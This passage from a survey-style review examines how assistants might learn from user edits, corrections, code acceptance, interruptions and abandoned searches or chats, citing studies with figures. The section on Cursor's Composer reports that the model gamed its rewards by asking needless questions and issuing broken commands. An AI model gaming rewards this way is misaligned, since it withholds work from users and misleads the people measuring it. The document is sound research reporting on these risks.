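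The real edits were also less informative. When people revised summaries for children, their versions averaged 88 word fragments. The simulated users rephrased far more, and their versions averaged 157. In one case the assistant correctly inferred that the user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record the lengths, and its later summaries were no shorter.

Gröner and Chiou's study is weak evidence against CIPHER and PREDICT themselves, because it used simpler algorithms and kept only 30 of the 76 people recruited. It is better evidence that simulated users, who apply their preferences consistently and never get tired, make learning from edits look too easy.

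### Three signals in one edit

Retraining changes the model itself. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one edited draft provides three kinds of training signal that researchers usually study separately. Let $x$ be the request and its context, $y$ the draft and $y'$ the edited version. The model $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible text, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before retraining.

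The first signal is the edited text as a target. Training raises the probability of writing the edited version, by maximising its average log-probability over the logged edits:

$$L_{\text{target}} = \operatorname{mean}\big[\log \pi(y' \mid x)\big]$$

The second is a comparison. The user changed $y$ into $y'$, so she presumably prefers $y'$. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the edited version more likely relative to the draft. It scores any text $t$ by how much more likely retraining has made it:

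$$s(t) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t \mid x)}$$

Training then raises the edited version's score above the draft's, by maximising

$$L_{\text{comparison}} = \operatorname{mean}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y') - s(y)\big)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to its old behaviour. This $\beta$ isn't the rationality parameter from the earlier choice model.

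The third signal is the edit distance, used as a cost. Training first fits a function $f$ that predicts the edit distance $c$ of a draft, by minimising the squared error

$$\operatorname{mean}\big[(f(x, y) - c)^2\big]$$

It then adjusts the model to write drafts with a low predicted cost and penalizes it for moving too far from the old model. Because $f$ may be wrong about unfamiliar drafts, Misra and colleagues use the highest cost consistent with the data.

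For the email to Priya, the target method makes the whole edited email more likely, including the word "Thursday". The comparison method makes it more likely than the stiff original. The cost method uses only how much she changed. Edit distance is a crude measure of importance. Changing Tuesday to Thursday takes one replacement but determines whether people come on the right day, while turning a sentence into a list takes several changes and matters much less. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that edit distance can vary widely even between drafts written to the same preferences.

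Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how people edit in order to prove anything about these methods. They call it the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Here $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a user changes $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal model. Suppose the ideal model writes an agenda as a list three times as often as it writes it as a sentence. Then users who get the sentence must turn it into a list three times as often as users who get the list turn it into a sentence. Another assumption is that users turn any draft into the best possible version with probability at least $\gamma$.

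Together, these assumptions mean that editing brings drafts closer to the ideal on average. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, the edited texts are at most a fifth as far from the ideal as the original drafts, but if $\gamma$ is 0.1, they may still be 90% as far away. The assumptions define the ideal text by the context alone, so they don't allow for information the assistant didn't have, such as the content of a phone call.

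The target method works well when people edit thoroughly, but otherwise it copies half-finished improvements. The comparison method only needs each edit to make the draft better, though the logged drafts must be varied enough to compare the candidate models. The cost method has an advantage when the edit distance is easy to predict and the old model already sometimes writes good drafts.

Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods but not the third, which they found too hard to implement. Language models again played the users. A thorough user edited drafts to fit every preference on a hidden list, and a partial user edited for a random few of them. The assistant trained on 10,000 to 20,000 drafts edited by one type of user, then wrote 200 new drafts for a thorough user. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

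| Training method | Summaries, thorough user in training | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparison | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, the target method did much worse on summaries after training on partial edits. For summaries, training on both signals together worked far better than training on either alone, but it was almost useless for emails with a partial user. The last row shows a method that keeps the three trained models and chooses one for each new draft. It favours the model whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, but sometimes tries the others in case they are better.

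Misra and colleagues recommend this last method because it had the smallest worst-case gap from the best result, at 0.159, though the single combined model was practically tied at 0.161. Both did much better than the separate methods, and this held when a different language model played the test user. But all the simulated users edited only to satisfy a list of style preferences, and none had information that the assistant lacked.

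### Edits that teach a model to invent things

Doctors often have information that the software drafting their notes lacks. Many now use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. A doctor may add something she saw but didn't say aloud, or a test result that arrived later.

Jeong and colleagues, some of whom work for Abridge, a company that develops such software, studied notes from 30,000 appointments across more than 50 specialties in the United States. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit. A language model flagged 57% of the notes. One of the researchers checked 20 and agreed with 80% of the flags, and multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%.

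A check of 20 notes leaves a wide margin of error. Since 16 of the 20 flags were correct, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, which would put the estimate between 32% and 54%. The calculation also ignores any ungrounded edits that the language model missed. Even 32% would mean that ungrounded edits are common, although this is the share of notes with at least one ungrounded edit, not the share of all edits.

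The researchers sort edits in three ways.

- *Clinical or non-clinical*: whether the edit changes medical content or only wording and layout. Clinical edits may correct an error, add an omission, remove unnecessary detail, make something more specific, or change how certain it sounds.
- *Grounded or ungrounded*: whether the information given to the model supports a clinical edit.
- *Global or personal*: whether most clinicians would want the edit or it reflects one person's habits.

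In the email to Priya, the corrected time would be a grounded change of content, "Thursday" an ungrounded one, and "Hi" a personal change of style.

Ungrounded edits are risky training targets because they add information that isn't in the model's input. If a doctor adds a potassium result that the input doesn't contain, the model can reduce its error only by learning to write plausible potassium results. It may therefore learn to invent facts, even though the doctor's edit was correct.

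Real edited notes aren't public, so Jeong and colleagues tested this on a semi-synthetic set that they could share, built from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small language models drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the real clinician's summary for that patient. The added facts were therefore real, but no clinician had made the edits. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and judged them all reasonable.

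The researchers first trained each model on the raw edited summaries. They scored each model's summaries on how closely the medical terms matched those in the clinicians' summaries (from 0 to 1) and how accurately the summaries reflected the patient's earlier notes (from 1 to 5).

| Model | Match with clinician, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.229 to 0.359 | 2.32 to 2.14 |
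| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.253 to 0.380 | 3.39 to 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.290 to 0.363 | 2.92 to 1.95 |

After training, all three models wrote more like clinicians but also made more unsupported statements. A company that measured only how closely the models' summaries matched clinicians' summaries would have concluded that the training had worked.

The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to filter the edits. It split each edited summary into atomic edits, labelled them in the three ways above, and undid the unwanted ones, for example by deleting ungrounded additions and restoring the draft's original wording. One filter removed only ungrounded edits, and a stricter one also removed personal edits.

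Models trained on filtered edits generally kept much of their improved match with clinicians' summaries and lost little or no accuracy. Their statements became better supported as the researchers removed more ungrounded edits. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten patients. For eight, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on unfiltered edits. Training with the first filter produced summaries at least as well supported as the untrained model's for nine patients, and training with the stricter filter did so for six. With so few patients, the difference between the filters means little.

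The filter worked even though its labels were often wrong. For one model's drafts, it agreed with clinicians about whether an edit was grounded in 78% of cases. It agreed with experts about whether an edit was global or personal in only 13 of 25 cases, about the rate expected by chance. Such errors are a problem for any system that treats global and personal edits differently. Personal edits are mostly noise when a company trains one model for all its users, but CIPHER depends on them.

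The simulated edits may exaggerate the danger, because GPT-5.5 added every detail from the clinician's summary that the draft lacked, and a busy doctor would probably add fewer. Some details may also have seemed ungrounded only because the database lacked the relevant notes. But the mechanism isn't specific to medicine. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), people edited AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents, even though they had given the model a list of details beforehand. One writer changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call", which the model may have had no way to know.

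### What does an unedited draft show?

An unedited draft is as ambiguous as an untouched thermostat schedule, and the learning methods treat it differently. CIPHER stores the preference it used as if the user had confirmed it. The target method trains the model to write the same draft again, and the cost method gives the draft a perfect score. The comparison method learns nothing, because $y$ and $y'$ are identical, so the difference in its formula is zero.

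Gröner and Chiou interpreted a lack of edits in the opposite way to CIPHER. They excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged because they assumed those people weren't taking the task seriously.

As with the thermostat, silence is weaker evidence of approval when correcting takes more effort or the user is in a hurry.

People leave most drafts alone. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote another paragraph for each, and the writers had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it 23% of the time, usually slightly.

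For some paragraphs, the model received the writer's own paragraph or a list of reasons. For others, it received only a number from 0 to 100 showing how far the writer agreed with a proposal, and had to generate the reasons itself. Writers still edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs generated from only a number.

This wasn't just laziness. The writers had already written their own paragraphs, so they could have chosen those with no extra effort, but they preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. About half of those who did said that it reflected their opinion better. (A later section covers whether drafts can also change the writer's opinion.)

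Yet the writers hadn't approved of everything in the text. Readers who didn't know who or what had written the paragraphs rated the same writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales when AI had helped. Most of the writers said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme.

Röttger and colleagues then warned a new group of 669 writers about such effects before they edited. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred. The researchers infer that people are unlikely to be accepting the AI text because they are unaware of these effects. That inference may be too strong, because a general warning doesn't show writers which sentences sound extreme. But the results show that people can prefer a draft overall while disliking some of its features, so a system shouldn't treat an unedited draft as approval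 of each sentence.

The same problem applies to the unedited parts of an edited draft. The 81 participants in Baumler and colleagues' study chose tasks in which their personal style mattered to them, and spent at least two minutes editing each draft. The researchers measured style with a model trained to recognise authors. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the edited drafts were still closer to AI writing than to what the person wrote alone. The participants didn't seem to notice, and rated the edited drafts as just as representative of their style as their unassisted writing.

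Users may have missed features of the AI's style that they would have changed if someone had pointed them out, or they may not have minded those features. The measurement could also be at fault, because the researchers compared different kinds of text, such as one person's wedding vows with her apology letter. In any case, a system that uses the edited drafts as training targets will largely relearn its own style.

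A system will also learn from small edits that are hard to interpret. Participants replaced "cozy" with "comfortable" and "assistance" with "help", and some introduced what looked like typing errors. These irregularities made the text more like the person's own writing, but few people would want an assistant to reproduce their typos.

### Accepted and deleted code

Programming tools get similar feedback in much larger amounts. As a programmer types, the tool suggests the next few words or lines, and she either accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. Accepting a suggestion is like leaving a draft unedited, and deleting the accepted code later is like editing the draft.

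Early tools used this feedback to decide when to show a suggestion. According to Cursor, which makes a programming tool, the developer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot scored each possible suggestion using 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's best guess is that the score predicted the chance of acceptance. A filter like this limits what a company can learn, since nobody can accept or reject a suggestion they never see.

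In 2025, Cursor used acceptances and rejections to retrain the suggestion model itself. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies, describes the aim as making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above a target. A simple system of rewards can do this. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

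$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%.

Cursor reported that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer suggestions that they would have rejected. This made the tool less distracting, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

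Acceptance is also a hasty judgement. A programmer may accept ten lines because two of them are useful, then delete the rest. According to the tutorial site Daily Dose of DS, Cursor began using later evidence in March 2026 to train Composer, a model that makes larger changes to code. It rewarded the model based on signs such as whether the user kept the change or sent a dissatisfied message (the next section covers such messages). Cursor could release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, Cursor found that Composer's changes stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied messages fell by 3.13%.

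Code that survives is better evidence of what users want than code they have just accepted, though it may survive because nobody has read it. The rewards also had a loophole, because a user has nothing to delete if the model changes nothing. According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, Composer learned to put off making changes by asking unnecessary questions, and to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands.

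## What do rephrasing, pushback and undo tell an assistant?

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can reply and say why, which she can't do by skipping a song or turning a dial. Her reply may also contain a new wish, a change of mind or a detail she forgot to mention the first time, and the assistant has to work out which.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts replies such as rephrasing and pushback into five categories taken from earlier work. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe for eight people and gets one that serves four.

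| Category | Possible reply | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing | "I need soup for eight people" | It missed part of the request |
| Correcting | "This serves four, so double everything" | What is wrong and how to fix it |
| Objecting without a correction | "That's not right" | Something is wrong |
| Asking for clarification | "Is this really enough for eight?" | The user has a doubt, perhaps a mistaken one |
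| Praise | "Lovely, thanks" | The answer was acceptable, or the user is polite |

Researchers use the label "asking for clarification" differently. Liu and colleagues define it as asking for information that the answer lacked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, use it when a user doubts the answer or asks the assistant to check it.

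### Finding feedback in conversation logs

Liu and colleagues labelled the user messages in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat contains conversations with GPT models, which people could use for free if they shared their logs. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

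Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on the categories, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce). The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to label many more conversations. When checked against the researchers' labels, it found only 36% of the feedback, and only 30% of the messages it labelled as negative feedback really were. A system that learns from such labels will often mistake an ordinary follow-up question for a complaint.

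Praise has its own problem. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused. A company that simply promotes praised answers could therefore make its model easier to misuse. (A later section covers models trained to please.)

### Does feedback lead to better answers?

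Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from what a complaint says as well as from the fact that someone complained. They took requests whose first answer had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice more, once from the request alone and once from the request, the first answer and the complaint. A reward model, which scores answers roughly as a person might, then compared the two new answers.

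Even when the reward model could see the user's complaint, it scored the answer written using that complaint higher only 48% of the time on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat. When it could see only the original request, those figures fell to 19% and 9%.

The researchers also trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each kind of answer. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on a sample from WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions. Each pair below lists the score after training on answers written without the complaint, then the score after training on answers written with it.

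| Model and source of conversations | Short questions | Longer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53, 6.68 | 28.7, 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38, 6.86 | 28.0, 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87, 5.86 | 49.0, 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77, 6.32 | 51.7, 31.8 |

Complaints helped with short questions in three cases out of four, but made the models worse at longer questions every time. Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Complaints may help only with easier tasks. Or a model that learns to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely, which would hurt it on WildBench, where requests tend to be explicit.

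Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is useful but AI judges fail to notice its value. They first tested this by having a model spoil good answers to 500 hard questions. It spoiled each answer in four ways, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. The model also wrote complaints that a user might send. A large model (Gemini-3-Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised each spoiled answer, once with the complaint and once without.

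The complaint raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 49% to 81% for the small one. More detailed complaints helped more. For the small model, a complaint that gave the solution added 32 percentage points, one that only identified the problem added 17, and even one that only said the answer was wrong added 10.

The researchers then repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Including the complaint raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But when an AI judge compared the two revisions, it more often chose the one written without the complaint. In cases where only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

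The planted errors give good evidence that AI judges miss real improvements. When the large model had fixed a planted error only with the complaint's help, the judge chose the corrected answer just 55% of the time. Yet it chose the original answer over the spoiled one at least 97% of the time when they differed only in the planted error. The judge seems to overlook errors when the rest of the answer has changed too, especially if the faulty answer has better formatting.

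The evidence from real conversations is weaker, because nobody knew the right answer in advance. An AI judge counted a problem as resolved if the revision did what the complaint asked, which favors revisions written to satisfy the complaint. Human annotators reviewed 65 of these verdicts, and agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The 34% and 54% figures depend on these verdicts, and some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been reasonable choices.

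It also isn't clear that biased judges explain Liu and colleagues' results. GPT-4 scored both sets of questions, and scores rose on one and fell on the other. Judges may be worse at noticing improvements on harder questions, but that alone would hide a gain, not cause a fall from 52 to 32. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to apply to training, but they tested only revisions. They tried having people compare the revisions but found it too difficult, because the answers were long and often needed specialist knowledge. Neither study asked the users who complained, who would be best placed to judge.

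### Corrections that apply to one person

The two studies also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify complaints and kept only the 47.9% that it classified as improving the answer for anyone asking the same question. The rest reflected personal taste or circumstances, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan.

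The assistant had no way to get this information, as with the meeting that moved to Thursday in the earlier email example. If a company trains one model on everyone's corrections, the model may start giving vegan recipes to people who only asked for pasta.

This may explain part of Liu and colleagues' results. A reward model given only a request for pasta would reasonably score an ordinary recipe above a vegan one. Training on many answers like the vegan recipe could also teach a model to add requirements that nobody mentioned, which would worsen its performance on WildBench's detailed requests.

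A system could instead store personal corrections in the user's own profile and use general ones to train the shared model, but it would first have to tell them apart. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the language model's decisions in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, but the reviewer saw each decision and the reasoning behind it first, which may have encouraged agreement. The filter for doctors' edits in the previous section did no better than chance at a similar task.

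Some corrections also look like personal taste individually but can reveal a general problem when many users make them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues class "Make it shorter" as a matter of taste. But if 80 out of 100 people who ask the same question want a shorter answer, the standard answer is probably too long. A filter that evaluates each complaint separately can't detect this.

### Rephrasing a voice command

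Voice assistants avoid some of these difficulties because many of their errors are the same for everyone. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon's Alexa learned from people who repeated themselves. In one example, Alexa mishears a request for the band Imagine Dragons as "play maj and dragons" and can't find it. Some people give up or ask for something else, but others say the name again more clearly, and Alexa can learn from them what the misheard request meant.

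The system used three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers. It grouped requests into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between one request and the next. It marked a session as a failure if the user told Alexa to stop or left after an error message, and as a success otherwise.

For a failed request $s$, the system scores each possible replacement $t$:

$$\text{score}(t) = P(\text{success} \mid t) \times \sum_n P_n(t \mid s)$$

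Here $P_n(t \mid s)$ is the chance that someone who makes request $s$ makes request $t$ exactly $n$ steps later. Suppose 60% of people whose request Alexa misheard go on to say "play imagine dragons", which succeeds 90% of the time. Another 10% ask for pop music, which succeeds 95% of the time. The scores are 0.54 and about 0.10, so the system chooses Imagine Dragons. The system adopts a replacement only if the replacement's score is higher than the original request's chance of success, which here is close to zero.

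From then on, Alexa silently replaces the misheard request for everyone. It doesn't ask for confirmation, because the designers thought frequent questions would be annoying too. In live tests, the replacements improved about 12 requests for each one they made worse, and cut the failure rate by more than 30%.

In these figures, silence counts as success, even when someone is just too busy to stop the wrong song. Stopping the right song to answer the phone counts as a failure, although pooling millions of sessions should make such accidents matter less. Pooling also favours the majority. If 95 of every 100 people who request a title want a hit and the other five want an obscure song with a similar name, a replacement that sends everyone to the hit will always fail those five.

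The replacements also change the evidence collected later. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), another Amazon paper, points out that people react to the replacement rather than to their original request, which can make the system worse over time. For example, if Alexa always replaces a request, the logs no longer contain examples of what happens without the change. The paper's revised system tracks how each replacement performs and adds some randomness to its decisions. It reduced failures by up to 31% and adapted faster when customers' preferences changed.

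### Pressing undo

Undo can point to a fault in the software. In *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems*, Akers, Simpson and colleagues (2009) studied 35 people using SketchUp, a program for drawing 3D models. They compared the problems they found by examining each use of undo or erase with the problems participants reported. Undo and erase together revealed over 90% of the severe problems, including several that self-reports alone would have missed.

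People may not report a problem if they blame themselves for it or have already worked around it, so it is useful to track undo as well as ask them. But the 90% figure is the share of problems the method catches, and it doesn't measure how often undo comes from a problem. A designer may move a wall to see how it looks and then undo the move without having any problem with the software.

Researchers need to see what happened around an undo to find its cause. In *Backtracking events as indicators*, Akers, Jeffries and colleagues (2012) matched undo events to screen recordings. Their three experiments suggest that this can be a cheaper alternative to laboratory testing. An automatic system that only counts undos lacks these recordings, so it could mistake a user's confusion about a tool for dislike of it.

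### Interrupting and correcting coding agents

Coding agents can read files, change code and run commands for many minutes after a single message. Users can interrupt them during this work or object afterwards. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to make their logs public. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%, where a turn is one user message and the work that follows it.

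Baumann and colleagues divide pushback into corrections, rejections (such as "undo that") and reports that the code doesn't work. These need different responses because an agent can investigate a failure without learning anything about the user's preferences, whereas a user who rejects working code probably wanted something else.

The 46% figure includes changes of mind as well as agent mistakes, because the researchers count messages such as "on second thought, skip the tests" as corrections. A language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with people about whether a message was pushback in 79 out of 100 test cases. If all its errors went in one direction, the true figure could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 67%.

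The code that users kept is another sign of what they accepted. About 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in the versions users saved. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the saved code, but Baumann and colleagues note that those users may have checked the code less carefully. The developers were also early adopters working on public projects, so their habits may not be typical.

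Users often interrupted just as the agent finished a plan and was about to carry it out. That step made up 0.1% of the agents' recorded actions but was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. These interruptions are easier to interpret than most, because the user has just had the chance to read a specific proposal.

Other interruptions aren't objections. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code.

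| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To correct the agent or add technical context | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The list leaves out less common reasons, and Claude's classifications may be wrong. Even so, a system that treated every interruption as a rejection of the agent's work would misread at least the 14% that came from people who had what they needed or wanted to take over.

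Experience changes how people supervise the agent. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. But the share of sessions in which people let it act without approving each step also rose with experience, from about 20% among newer users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Their higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that experienced users are less satisfied. They may also attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it. A system that compares interruption rates should do so among people who use similar settings for similar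 work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in sessions that ran into trouble, users who seemed new to the task gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If beginners tend to leave where experts would explain the problem, an agent that learns only from corrections will learn mostly from experts.

Agents can also prevent some corrections by asking first, but the two sources disagree about how often they ask. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with agents asking questions in only about 3% of turns. The sources studied different users and may also have counted questions differently, because Baumann and colleagues seem to include only those the agent asks through a dedicated tool.

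An objection also depends on what the agent had just done. If a user complains that an agent saved its changes too early, her complaint doesn't apply to an agent that waits. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) therefore uses recorded sessions to infer what the user wanted, what would satisfy her and when she would raise each point. A simulated user then applies these conditions to a new agent.

To test this, the researchers replayed 89 sessions with a simulated user and two versions of the same agent. They told one version to avoid the actions the real user had objected to and the other to repeat them. They scored each version on how much of the work it completed and how many messages it needed from the simulated user. The version told to avoid those actions won 66% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. When the simulated user instead followed a script of the real user's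 messages, that version won only 56%, which could have been chance.

This suggests that a system can learn more from the reason for an objection than from its wording. But in about half of the replays, the simulated users asked for work that the real user had never requested.

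## What does it mean when people stop or leave?

People who interrupt a coding agent usually tell it what to do next, but people who close the window send nothing more, so the system has to infer why they left. People can abandon anything from a single film to a whole product, and the possible reasons differ at each level.

| What she leaves | Example | What it may reveal | What else could explain it |
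|---|---|---|---|
| An item | Stopping a film after ten minutes | The film doesn't suit her, at least tonight | She fell asleep |
| A task | Leaving a chatbot before it has fixed a bug | The help wasn't worth the effort | She spotted the fix herself |
| A session | Closing a music app | She has had enough for now | Her train arrived |
| A feature | Turning off automatic scheduling | She objects to that feature | Someone else at home turned it off |
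| A product | Cancelling a subscription | The product is worth less to her than its price | She has finished the series she joined for |

A conclusion about what a user thinks of one item may not hold for the whole service, or vice versa. Listeners often skip songs without leaving Spotify, and someone who cancels a film service may have loved every film she watched.

### Searches that end without a click

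If someone searches for "1 USD in GBP" and the results page shows the exchange rate, she has no reason to click. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called this *good abandonment*, meaning that the results page met the person's need without a click or another search. Their paper, *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, used Google's logs to challenge search engineers' long-standing practice of treating a search with no click as a failure.

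The researchers sampled searches from the United States, Japan and China that people had not followed with a click or another search within 24 hours. They judged from the wording of each search whether an ideal results page could have answered it. Such a page could answer a search for the weather in New York, but not one for free ringtones, which requires a download. Up to 55% of the abandoned searches on American phones passed this test, compared with 32% on American computers and 19% on Japanese ones. The researchers then checked Google's actual results for the searches that passed, and found that they clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of those on phones and 56% of those on computers. These figures depend on the researchers' guesses about what people wanted, because they had only the logs.

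AI-written answers give people another reason not to click. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a Google AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. Both differences remained after the researchers controlled for the type of search and differences between people.

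The researchers counted a session as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds. That person may have read the answer or given up, and the study didn't measure satisfaction. The researchers also retrieved the results pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

Later work tries to separate the two cases by examining what people do on the page. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) reports some success using only mouse movements in a small user study. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026), Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues at Microsoft asked trained judges to review recordings of whole search sessions and decide whether each search had succeeded. The judges decided that 53% of the 1,895 searches without a click had succeeded, and that 6.5% of the 5,009 searches with a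 click had failed. The sample deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so these aren't the rates for ordinary searches.

The researchers then trained a model to predict the judges' verdicts from behaviour. For a search without a click, it looks for four signs of success:

- The person spent a meaningful amount of time on the results page.
- She didn't scroll down immediately.
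- She didn't scan far down the page.
- She didn't reword the search in a way that suggested she was struggling.

The model combines these signs because each is ambiguous alone. Someone may stay on a page for a minute because she is reading the answer or because she can't find it. The model correctly classified 68% of the searches without a click, compared with 45% for an earlier rule.

A model that misjudges one search in three is unreliable for any one person, but it can still help compare two versions of a search engine if it makes similar errors on both. In one of Microsoft's experiments, a new ranking method increased clicks but reduced predicted good abandonment. Clicks alone suggested a clear improvement, but the new measure showed no significant change overall.

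*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 6,589 searches in which people had rated the AI overview themselves, from 1 to 5. Microsoft's judges had to infer whether these people were satisfied. Search engineers usually take more than 30 seconds on a linked page as a good sign. After an AI overview, that much time could mean that the overview failed to answer the question, or that it made the reader curious to learn more.

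A fixed rule based on clicks and reworded searches correlated at only 0.18 with people's ratings, and one based on reading time at 0.29. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to interpret each action in light of the question, the overview and the pages the person saw. Its predictions correlated at 0.46 with the ratings but were still wrong by an average of 1.1 points on the five-point scale.

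### Chats that end

The end of a chat is just as ambiguous. The instructions in the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) let participants end a conversation when they thought the task was complete or that continuing wouldn't help. Yet *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for detecting dissatisfaction with AI agents, lists an abrupt end to a session as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction, with the same weight as a thumbs-down.

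*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) analysed 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 students, linked to the students' own reports of how they had gone. Conversations with a single request failed 12% of the time, and those with follow-up requests failed 30% of the time. A system that assumed the user had given up in every single-request conversation would therefore have been wrong about roughly 66 of those 75 conversations.

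The students' notes suggest that many of the longer conversations were attempts to repair a bad answer. One student ended a long coding session because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". The number of repair attempts before a user leaves may therefore be a better clue than the departure itself. But the students chose which conversations to submit, so the failure rates may not apply to the rest of their chats.

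Complaints earlier in a conversation can also help, but many dissatisfied people don't complain clearly. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction from the user's next message, using ChatGPT conversations in which people had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The best methods scored about 33% on a measure where random guessing would score 17.8% and a perfect detector 100%. This approach also can't assess the last answer in a conversation, because no message follows it, so it misses the dissatisfaction of someone who leaves after a bad answer.

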